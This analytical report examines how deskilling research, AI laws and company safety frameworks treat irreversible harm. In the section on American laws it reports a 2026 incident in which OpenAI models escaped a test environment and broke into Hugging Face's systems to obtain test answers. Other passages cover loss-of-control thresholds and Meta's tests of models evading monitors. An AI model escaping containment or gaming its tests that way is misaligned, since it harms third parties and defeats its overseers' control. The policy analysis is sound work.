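Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days during the period when their unaided work was measured. That is plausible, but the Norwegian study did not test unaided skill during the AI period, so its results are consistent with either a temporary loss or no loss at all. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The results are better evidence against a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors than against a small one.

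Outside medicine, most experiments test people soon after removing the AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for 11 fraction problems and then removed it. These participants solved 71 per cent of the next three problems, against 77 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Those who reported using it mainly to get answers solved 65 per cent, while those who used it for hints solved 76 per cent. People are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, so reduced effort probably explains more of the gap than lost skill. Another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no harm to people's unaided answers after they had used AI, and a modest benefit for the less educated.

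Riva et al. and Yao both describe a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used AI during the trial did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not, but more of them did either well or badly, perhaps because some had learned from the AI while others had let it do the work. The junior lawyers' results suggest a risk of never-skilling, where trainees who rely on AI never learn to do the work themselves, though three months is too short to show what happens to a generation of trainees.

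The claim that lost skill might never return comes from theory. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a person's skill, H, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of work they delegate to AI, D. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting, and ε is a small allowance, set at 0.01, for learning from nothing. People learn only from work they do themselves, and they learn faster if they already know something. Someone with almost no skill therefore improves very slowly. Park, Kim and Han conclude that even removing the AI completely could not restore the skill.

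Their equation supports a weaker conclusion. If people do all the work themselves, so that D is 0, reaching half of full skill takes a little over four times as long from no skill as from a quarter. That delay may be ruinous for a hospital, but the skill does return. The loss lasts only if people keep delegating, which they will be tempted to do as long as the AI is better than they are. The model's rate of forgetting in medicine also comes from the disputed Polish result, so the model adds no independent evidence that such losses occur.

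### Italy's ChatGPT ban

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the Italian data protection authority. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian developers of open-source software with similar developers elsewhere and found that the ban cut the Italians' productivity by 6.4 per cent. After the ban ended, their productivity was not significantly different from its level before the ban.

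Kreitmeir and Raschky's study of the same ban, summarised in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), found that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. Some Italians may have kept using it through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, so both studies may understate the effect of a complete withdrawal. ChatGPT was also only a few months old at the time, so few employers can have reorganised their work around it.

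By 2026 some people relied on such models far more. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to work without the models for four days. They postponed tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and misjudged how long jobs would take. Some asked colleagues for help, which they had been avoiding, and two found this help more useful than the AI's. One student said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

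Ten volunteers are too few to show how common such reliance is, and they knew they would get the AI back within days. Postponing work makes sense during a short interruption but is useless if the service has gone for good. Workers can also cope well with interruptions. Yao cites a call-centre study in which workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

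### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry about dependence from firms and professions to humanity as a whole. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that need will weaken, and people will be less able to insist on being served. This would not require any person or AI system to seize power. Firms and governments would have good reasons for each step, because those that kept humans in charge would lose to rivals that did not.

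Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. At first, going back would be possible but expensive, as it is for the insurance firm. Later, people would no longer have the means to go back. Workers who want to reverse a policy can strike, but a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs their work. Influence lost in one area would also make it harder to recover influence in another. For example, voters might ask the state to restrain companies, but a state that got most of its revenue from those companies would have little reason to do so.

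One objection is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies spend more on them than on almost anyone else, because they vote and the law protects them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, in states that need those workers. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are a partial comparison, and many of them are unaccountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs taxpayers less, though Norway still needs its people to do nearly everything else.

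Another objection is that if AI systems do what people ask, people could use them to notice the loss of influence early, work out how to reverse it and negotiate an agreement to do so. Countries would still compete, and each might refuse to act first, but governments have sometimes restrained such competition, as they did with nuclear weapons. If the systems do not do what people ask, people have already lost control of them, and dependence is no longer the main obstacle.

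The argument for permanence therefore holds only if, in addition to growing reliance on AI, either no agreement can restrain competition or AI will not help people regain their influence. If neither condition holds, reversing gradual disempowerment could still involve great losses, and many people might live their whole lives under it, but a later generation could choose to accept those losses.

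## How AI laws define irreversible harm

Few AI laws define irreversible harm, although several use the word "irreversible" or a similar one. When officials explain the term, they usually describe harm that is irreversible in practice, such as the loss of a power substation that would take years to replace. The term's legal effect varies much more than its meaning. In Europe it can shorten a company's deadline for reporting an incident, while the main American state laws measure harm by deaths and dollar amounts instead.

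### "Irremediable" in human-rights standards

The word "irremediable" in AI policy comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles, which are not a treaty, describe what companies in any industry should do about harm to people's rights. Under them, a harm's severity depends on its scale, scope and "irremediable character".

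A 2012 guide from the UN human rights office defines scale as how grave the harm is, scope as how many people it affects, and irremediable character as any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money counts as a remedy only if it can bring about that restoration. By this test, an equivalent flat may be a remedy for the family that lost its home to a faulty benefits system, but a payment is not a remedy for the months the children spent in a hostel.

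This test concerns particular victims, so it fits physical irreversibility well and political irreversibility less well. It covers a citizen who loses the right to vote, but gives that loss no extra weight even though it may also take away everyone's means of repairing other harms.

Under the principles, companies that cannot deal with every harm at once should also start with "those that are most severe or where delayed response would make them irremediable". The second part of that rule gives priority to harms that people can still repair but soon won't be able to. For example, a company following it would try to contain a leaked file that had reached five people before dealing with an equally serious leak that had already reached thousands.

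The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adapted this scheme for AI. In November 2024, its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a method that helps governments and companies assess how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider the scale, scope and reversibility of a possible harm, together with its probability. Including democracy matters because a court can lose its independence before anyone can identify an individual victim. HUDERIA is guidance and is not legally binding.

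Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019 and covers only the federal government's own systems, requires departments to sort automated decisions into four levels of impact. Effects at the lowest level are often "reversible and brief", and those at the highest are often "irreversible, and are perpetual". At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. This is a weak safeguard if the official approves hundreds of decisions a day and has no time to examine each case.

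### Article 7 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists many of these uses, such as ranking job applicants. Article 7 allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to add a use to the list if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already there.

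One of the eleven criteria the Commission has to consider is how easily people can correct or reverse the system's outcomes with the technical means available. But outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

Without that clause, a company selling software for benefits claims could argue that its mistakes hardly matter because claimants can appeal. The clause covered only health and safety in the Commission's original 2021 proposal. Legislators later added fundamental rights, which include privacy and freedom from discrimination.

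The clause also makes reversibility almost useless for ranking harms. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and the clause treats all such harms as hard to reverse. An unfair job rejection therefore counts as hard to reverse, just as a fatal misdiagnosis does. The Commission has to distinguish them by other criteria, including how intense the harm is and how many people it could affect.

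Two more criteria concern whether people can escape or repair a harm. The first is how far people depend on the system's decision because they cannot reasonably opt out. This covers a patient's dependence on the decision, but not a hospital's dependence on its AI to operate. The second is whether existing law offers effective redress, not counting claims for damages. Like the UN guide, the Act doesn't treat possible compensation as proof that a harm can be repaired.

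The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the wording of Article 7, but it postponed the rules for uses on the annex's list until 2 December 2027.

### "Serious and irreversible disruption"

The AI Act uses the word "irreversible" itself when it defines a serious incident, which a company has to report to the authorities. Article 3(49) lists four results that make an incident serious:

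- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act's reporting rules, only disruption to infrastructure has to be irreversible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a temporary impairment of the body as serious harm to health, so a broken arm that heals in six weeks could be reportable. A fault that stopped a country's card payments for two days might not be reportable if it hurt nobody and the banks recovered every record.

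The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the draft's approach to infrastructure as "two-tiered". Seriousness depends on effects such as an imminent threat to life, while irreversibility depends on how hard the damage is to repair. The draft gives five things to consider when judging irreversibility:

- whether someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available;
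- contamination of water, soil or air;
- the loss or corruption of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct;
- the permanent loss of a critical point in a network, such as a rail junction or substation, whose repair or replacement would take years;
- the loss of a satellite, if replacing it would need a long procedure.

These are mostly cases of practical irreversibility. Engineers can build another substation, but the people who rely on it cannot wait years for power. But the draft doesn't set a uniform time limit. Equipment that is "not readily available" might arrive in three months, and polluted air might clear in a week.

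The draft also confuses restoring the infrastructure's operation with restoring its parts. The Act refers to a disruption of operation, but most of the draft's examples concern damage to parts. If an AI system's mistake destroyed a substation and engineers rerouted the power within a day, operation would have recovered even though the substation would take two years to replace. The Act's wording suggests that this disruption would be reversible, while the draft suggests that it would not.

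The draft's example of lost records covers data that no longer exists, but informational harm is irreversible when too many people have the data. If a fault permanently erased a hospital's patient records, the draft would help to classify the loss as irreversible. If the same fault published the records, the hospital would still have them and could go on treating patients. If the company had to report the leak at all, it would report it as a breach of fundamental rights, and the draft limits those reports to significant interference on a large scale. The spread of one patient's file across the internet would probably not meet that standard.

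The EU has dealt with one harm of this kind, sexual deepfakes, through a ban on certain AI systems, though the ban doesn't use the word "irreversible". Since 2 December 2026, under the EU's Omnibus, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU that are meant to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can readily get such images from it and the supplier has no adequate safeguards. It does more about sexual deepfakes than a reporting rule could, because it applies before anyone has an image to copy.

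### Reporting deadlines

Companies have to report most serious incidents immediately, and no later than a deadline that depends on the type of incident. The AI Act sets these deadlines for high-risk systems, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists similar ones for the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

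| Incident | High-risk systems | Most powerful general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement across several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

It seems odd to treat a ruined substation as more urgent than a death, which is irreversible in principle. Faster reporting can be justified if the same software controls other substations, because a warning might save them. The European Commission describes early warning as one purpose of the reports. But that reason applies equally to disruptions that engineers can repair, and reporting within two days cannot reverse permanent damage.

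The reporting deadline depends more on the state of the equipment than on the danger to people. If a high-risk AI system's malfunction had caused the hypothetical January blackout that killed 600 people, and engineers only had to switch equipment back on, the company could take up to ten days to report the deaths. If the malfunction had instead destroyed transformers that took years to replace, the company would have two days, even if nobody had died.

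It may be unclear after two days whether a disruption is irreversible. In that case, the draft guidance tells companies to send an initial report anyway. This is sensible, and it means the two-day deadline also covers serious disruptions that might turn out to be irreversible.

The draft's two-day deadline could also apply to some political harm, because the draft's examples of widespread harm to people's collective interests include harm to "the functioning of democratic institutions". But the conduct would have to break EU law and affect people in several countries, so the rule might not cover a government that used AI to entrench itself at home. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could include some of the systems most useful in a coup.

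The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches comes closest to covering informational irreversibility, because it applies to the theft of a model's weights. The company must report the theft even if the thief has not yet used the model to hurt anyone.

The meaning of "irreversible" could still change. In autumn 2025, the European Commission used its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* to ask companies and others whether the examples in its draft guidance were right. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendments, which did not change Article 3(49) or the deadlines. The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems took effect in August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect for now because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until at least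 December 2027. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the best legal description of practical irreversibility. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

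Signatories have to identify the "systemic risks" of their most powerful models. Four risks always count: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for others, using the considerations in an appendix. Some characteristics are essential, such as the harm's ability to spread at scale. Appendix 1.2.2 lists "contributing" characteristics, which support treating a risk as systemic but are not required.

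One of these is that a risk is difficult or impossible to reverse. The Code's description covers permanent changes and lasting ones that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to put right. This is looser than Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test, which requires that no motivated group could reverse the change. If a country could remove a faulty AI system only by spending a tenth of its income for fifteen years, the change would meet the Code's description but might fail their test.

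The Code does not specify whose effort has to be extraordinary. A developer that judges by what a rich government could do will find far fewer irreversible risks than one that judges by what the victims could do.

The appendix lists speed and irreversibility as separate characteristics. Dependence on AI might build up over ten years, giving everyone plenty of time to notice it, and still be extremely hard to undo. Because the Code does not require a risk to be both fast and irreversible, a developer can treat the difficulty of reversing dependence as a reason to include it, even though the harm is slow.

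Irreversibility has limited force as a contributing characteristic because the four named risks count whether or not the harm is reversible. It matters only when a developer is deciding whether to add another risk. It could matter most for concentration of power, which the Code mentions among the further examples to consider. But the developer makes the first judgement and may be reluctant to conclude that its own product could help someone seize power permanently.

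Making irreversibility a requirement would probably be worse. A developer could then leave out a serious risk by arguing that recovery was possible in theory, as it is for almost any political harm.

### American laws that count deaths and dollars

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

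Reversibility is not part of the definition, although an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned warned in 2025 of potentially irreversible harms. Property damage of $1.1 billion would meet the threshold even if builders could repair all of it within a year. Fifty deaths would not meet it, and neither would a bloodless, irreversible seizure of power, unless the seizure destroyed a great deal of property.

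The definition also excludes information a model provides if much the same information is publicly available elsewhere. This exclusion is reasonable for a single fact, but it ignores attention hazards, which arise when a model picks out the most dangerous material from what is already public.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar threshold. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 set the number of dead or seriously injured at 100, but later amendments brought it into line with California's. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois, in its SB 315, use identical terms to define the incidents that developers must report.

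Three of the four types of reportable incident require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. This is poorly suited to informational irreversibility, because the developer's best chance of recovering the weights is in the first hours, when perhaps one thief has them, but the duty to report may not arise until months later, when someone uses a copy to hurt people. Arnold and Llerena recommend making model theft and loss of control reportable even when they have caused no harm.

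An incident in July 2026 showed how much these definitions can leave out. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computers when the models escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth type of incident could apply. For that type, a model must have deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think it arguable whether the incident met each of these conditions, and consider the last the hardest to meet.

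Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident was reportable in Europe, though similar future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office.

The American approach has one clear advantage. Officials can count deaths and add up repair costs, so they don't have to predict within two days whether a substation will ever work again. California's rule about urgency is also more logical, because the shorter deadline applies when a quick response might still save someone. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

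Counting deaths works much less well for the frameworks, because developers write them before anything has happened and so have to predict the number of deaths as well. The definition also gives developers no reason to plan for a permanent harm that kills 50 or fewer people.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, grades an AI system's risks by how capable the system is and by where and how widely people use it. It doesn't use irreversibility as a grading factor.

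### The texts compared

| Text | Wording | Kinds covered | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | "Irremediable character" | Mainly physical, but any harm to a person's rights | Not binding; guides which harms companies deal with first |
| HUDERIA | Reversibility, alongside scale, scope and probability | Physical, and political through effects on democracy | Voluntary assessment |
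| Canada's directive | From "reversible and brief" to "irreversible, and are perpetual" | Mainly harm to individuals and communities | A human makes the final decision at the top two levels |
| AI Act, Article 7(2) | Not "easily corrigible or reversible" | Any harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Supports adding a use to the high-risk list, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | "Serious and irreversible disruption" | Physical, for critical infrastructure only | Report within 2 days |
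| European Commission draft guidance | Five factors, including records nobody can restore | Physical, plus destroyed data but not leaked data | Explains Article 3(49); not final |
| EU Code of Practice | "Extraordinary effort, resources, or time", or permanent | All three | Helps signatories decide which further risks to include |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None; more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Physical, including repairable damage | Determines which risks developers plan for and helps define reportable incidents |
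| China's framework 2.0 | None among its three grading factors | None specifically | Guidance only |

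## How AI companies' safety frameworks define irremediable harm

AI companies have to decide which dangers to test for before any harm has happened. Meta and OpenAI do this partly by asking whether a harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

Meta (2025) published this criterion in February, in the first version of its Frontier AI Framework, as one of four that a risk had to meet. The other three were that there was a plausible path to the outcome, that the outcome was catastrophic, and that nobody could already bring it about with existing tools. In April, OpenAI adopted a very similar list for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework and credited Meta in a footnote. OpenAI added a fifth criterion, that tests can measure the abilities that would lead to the harm. In June, the Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong, included the idea of irremediable harm in its report on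 such frameworks, but used the words "potentially irreversible".

### What the criterion requires

Meta and OpenAI explain the criterion in almost the same words. Once the outcome has happened, either people feel its harms immediately or the harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

Because of the word "or", a sudden harm qualifies even if engineers could repair it completely. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* omitted this alternative, giving the five criteria as "plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible". The Frontier Model Forum's report describes the frameworks in one place as covering risks that are "severe and irreversible", but in another as suited to harms that are either instantaneous or potentially irreversible.

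It makes sense to group sudden harms with irremediable ones because a company can't rely on responding to either afterwards. A sudden harm leaves no time to respond, and no response would work against an irremediable one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the criteria, describes them as a way to choose the risks the company should prepare for in advance. The Forum's explanation, that these risks usually come without adequate warning, is narrower. It fits a sudden cyberattack but not a government that spends eight years taking over the courts.

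The word "feasible" makes this a test of practical irreversibility. A vaccine that scientists could invent in theory would not be a feasible remedy if nobody could make enough of it before most of the deaths. But neither company specifies whose abilities count, what cost would be too high or how long a remedy may take. Whether a remedy is feasible can depend on who has to apply it. When PHP's developers released their fix in October 2026, large hosting companies could install it quickly, but the owners of perhaps half the vulnerable systems may never do so.

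The result also depends on which event a company treats as the outcome. If the outcome is that a disease kills 10,000 people, the harm is immediate by definition, as every harm would be on that reading. Requiring harm to be immediate excludes something only if the outcome is an earlier event, such as the release of the germ. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the company's first framework in April 2026, lists both kinds of outcome. One is large financial losses from automated fraud, which are already a harm. Another is the "proliferation" of known biological or chemical weapons among people with little or moderate skill, which may not have hurt anyone yet.

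A risk must also meet all the other criteria, which differ between the companies. OpenAI measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a loss can be severe even if it is fully repairable. Meta defines a catastrophic outcome as one with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". Irreversibility therefore appears twice in Meta's list, although "potentially irreversible" is a weak requirement.

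### Four cases

The table applies OpenAI's wording to four invented cases.

| Case | Do people feel severe harm at once? | Is there no feasible remedy? | Instantaneous or irremediable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-day payments outage | Yes | No, banks can repair it | Yes |
| Government entrenched over eight years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic of a new germ | No | Probably | Probably |
| Leaked weapon method | No | Not for the leak, but possibly for the harm | No, unless an attack is inevitable |

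In the first case, attackers use an AI model to freeze a large country's payment system. Banks restore every account within four days and nobody dies, but businesses lose $300 billion. The case meets OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable because the harm is immediate, and the losses are large enough to count as severe under OpenAI's definition. It is less clear whether the case meets Meta's definition, which requires harm to be at least potentially irreversible, because these effects may not be. But Meta includes "significant financial loss" in its cyber outcomes without requiring that the loss be permanent, so it apparently does not apply its definition that strictly.

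In one case, a government uses AI to watch its opponents and replace officials who might refuse orders, until nobody can remove it. This harm is gradual but irremediable by the end, so it meets OpenAI's criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. It would probably fail OpenAI's other criteria, because a takeover may kill few people and do little economic damage, and it isn't obvious what test could measure how much a model would contribute to one.

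An epidemic spreads over months, which leaves time to respond, so whether its harm is irremediable depends on whether quarantine, drugs or vaccines could keep deaths below the threshold. They might not for a new pathogen, and OpenAI says society would have few safeguards against one. The case for calling the harm irremediable is weaker for a known disease with a good treatment, but OpenAI's "High" threshold also covers help with known biological threats. OpenAI seems to judge the category by its worst members, which is reasonable when a single test score has to represent the whole category.

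If someone gets instructions for a weapon from a model and posts them online, where thousands of people copy them, nobody can recall the instructions. But nobody has suffered severe harm yet, and nobody will unless someone builds the weapon. Read literally, the criterion therefore excludes the leak, even though it is one of the clearest examples of an irreversible event. OpenAI considers the leak only as a step towards an attack. Meta lists proliferation as an outcome, which comes closer to treating the spread itself as the thing to prevent.

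### Published weights and other companies' models

Informational irreversibility affects how the companies test a model more than which dangers they choose to cover. A company can tighten the filters on a model that runs on its own servers, but not on one whose weights it has published. OpenAI therefore treats the release of weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and says that its tests should then allow for attackers who retrain the model. Meta, which has published the weights of many of its models, makes a similar allowance and commits to updating its public risk report if it moves a model from closed to open release.

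Irremediable harms were singled out because companies have to prevent them, but the safeguards Meta describes are not always as strong as that would seem to require. For example, Meta sets minimum scores on a test called BioTIER for models with dangerous biological abilities. A model should respond safely to at least 80 per cent of the requests, and to at least 40 per cent when attackers use typical methods of getting round its refusals. A model that only just met the lower figure would respond unsafely to about 60 per cent of such attacks. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried five times would have only about a 1 per cent chance of failing every time. Meta says it may raise the minimum scores where the danger is greater, and a single unsafe answer would still leave an attacker far from having a weapon.

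One company's release can also affect another company's safety requirements. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would still have to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The provision makes sense, since withholding an ability does less good once people can get it elsewhere. But if the competitor has published the model's weights, the extra danger is permanent, and OpenAI may never have a reason to restore its old standard.

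### What OpenAI added, demoted and removed

When OpenAI introduced its new criteria, it also split the model autonomy category from the first version of its framework into three. It tracks one of them, AI self-improvement, with thresholds and required safeguards. The other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds because it did not think its accounts of how they would cause harm were mature enough.

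OpenAI justified tracking self-improvement by calling it a "potentially irremediable" risk. The danger is that AI research speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than the company can detect and control them. At the Critical threshold, a model could do the work of a superhuman research scientist or, for several months running, cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024.

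A company that speeds up its research can slow down again, so faster research is not in itself irremediable. In August 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Acceleration becomes irremediable only if it leads to something else, such as a model that people can no longer control or a race that no company dares to leave. OpenAI was right to track acceleration, since a pause might come too late once that has happened. But it applied the criterion generously, because the criterion requires harm to be inevitable, not just potentially so.

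OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category, even though few harms are more sudden or harder to repair than a nuclear explosion. It explained that a company cannot fully study the danger because much of the necessary information is classified, and that anyone building a bomb also needs fissile material and special equipment. Meta leaves these weapons out of its main list for a similar reason. A danger can therefore be as irremediable as any other and still get less testing because it is hard to measure or because something other than knowledge limits attackers.

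The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk category, with a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Version 2 includes persuasion as neither a tracked nor a research category. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not specify which criterion they failed. The same sentence refers to the company's definition of severe harm, which suggests that severity was the problem. A manipulated election might not meet that definition, because it might kill nobody and have no clear cost in dollars.

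OpenAI's other reasons were that it already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigated attempts to do so, and studied how persuasive its models were. It also thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and it supported state laws and an industry standard for showing where images and videos come from.

These measures are useful but not a reason to stop testing for the ability. OpenAI still tests for biological abilities, even though it thinks society has to act against engineered diseases as well and lists better pandemic preparedness among its responses to a Critical model.

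### The dispute over persuasion

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who analyzes AI companies' policies, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* to the removal of persuasion. The only technical explanation he could find was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought this requirement led to the wrong decision, arguing that persuasion could be impossible to undo or stop once it had started because the people who would have to undo it "would be persuaded not to".

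A harm can also go unremedied because nobody able to reverse it wants to. In the usual examples of irreversible harm, people want a remedy and can't get one, as when victims of a data leak want their privacy back. But suppose an AI model convinces 95 per cent of a country's voters that elections are a waste of money, and they vote to abolish them. At first, another vote might be enough to reverse the decision, so a remedy is technically feasible, but nobody with the power to call that vote wants one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test for practical irreversibility is whether any motivated group could reverse a change. This test does not work well here because the model has changed people's motivation.

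Mowshowitz accepted the purpose of the criterion. When he asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, about the requirement, it described it as looking "engineered rather than principled", which he called partly unfair. He wrote that if people can deal with a harm after it starts and muddle through, that is a good reason to leave it out. But he objected that OpenAI had in mind the persuasion problems of the time, such as fake accounts that spread propaganda, which are mundane and reversible, and assumed that later ones would be too. He expected the serious problems to begin well below the old Critical threshold. He also pointed out that a model at that threshold could convince people that it was not dangerous, making the problem hard to discover after release.

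The argument is strongest for a model that can persuade nearly everyone and keep them persuaded, which would be a very unusual ability. If a model convinced only a third of voters, the others would still be motivated to argue back and could use AI models of their own. People also change their minds without much help. Many leave cults that once had complete control over what they believed.

A weaker version of the argument requires only that people act on the persuasion, while it lasts, in a way that has lasting effects. A Turkish voter who supported the 2010 constitutional package and regretted it a year later could not take back the government's new power over the courts. Similarly, a model that changed enough votes for one month could help put a government in power that then protected itself from the next election. This is a good reason for OpenAI to have kept persuasion at least as a research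 category, which requires no proof that the harm meets all five criteria.

Mowshowitz made a related objection about dangers that nobody has thought of. The first version of the framework treated these "unknown unknowns" as a separate category. Under version 2, OpenAI adds a danger to the list once it learns about it. That works only if people can repair the harm from the first case, so it fails for the harms that the irremediable half of the criterion is meant to cover.

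### Meta's second version

Meta kept all four criteria in 2026 but added that some catastrophic harms may not qualify because, for example, they may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". Meta calls these harms serious and says it deals with them through other safety processes.

Meta's explanation does not match its criterion. Because the criterion is an "or" test, it should exclude a gradual harm only if people can also remedy it. Meta's sentence suggests that being gradual may be enough to exclude a harm. On that reading, the framework would not cover the government that entrenched itself over eight years, even if nobody could ever remove it. Meta also applies the explanation inconsistently. Its cyber outcomes include fraud in which criminals use AI to win victims' trust before taking their money. Such fraud is usually gradual, and banks can sometimes return part of the loss.

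The new version also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In 2025, Meta labelled its Critical level "stop development" and its High level "do not release". The labels are now "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations". The Critical level is also easier to reach. In 2025, a model had to be the essential factor that made a threat scenario possible, but now it also qualifies if developing it further could contribute substantially to one. More models may therefore count as Critical, but Meta relies more on its safeguards working.

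The largest addition is loss of control. Meta uses the term only when people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, and "cannot feasibly regain" that power. Practical irreversibility is therefore part of the definition, and an escape that engineers reversed within hours would not count.

A company cannot wait for such a loss of control before responding, so Meta looks for two earlier failures, losing the ability to judge whether a model is safe before release and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Meta chose these because many ways of losing control would first require one of them, and because it can measure the model capabilities involved. For example, it checks whether a model can do software work that would take a human professional two hours or more, and whether it can carry out a second, conflicting task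 without doing the first noticeably worse. A model that can do either gets harder tests, including whether it can identify the systems monitoring it and get past them undetected.

Meta assumes that a permanent loss of human control would eventually lead to catastrophe, because no system would always work as intended. It does not try to predict when this would happen. This is a sensible way to apply the irremediable part of the criterion, since whether a disaster takes a week or ten years matters little if nobody can prevent it in the meantime.

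The frameworks give less attention to dependence on AI. Meta describes how people might rely on AI for so long that they lose the skill to supervise it and can no longer step in when it malfunctions. It accepts that this could happen gradually and without anyone intending it. Meta lists this as an emerging risk but sets no threshold, because it considers the available tests for such risks too immature. Difficulty of measurement also determined how OpenAI treated nuclear weapons.

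### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI restored persuasion to its published policies by listing "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the EU Code of Practice requires of signatories. OpenAI's description of the category includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes.

The company still treats manipulation differently from the other risks on the list. It has set three tiers of capability for cyberattack, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and says monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than testing before release.

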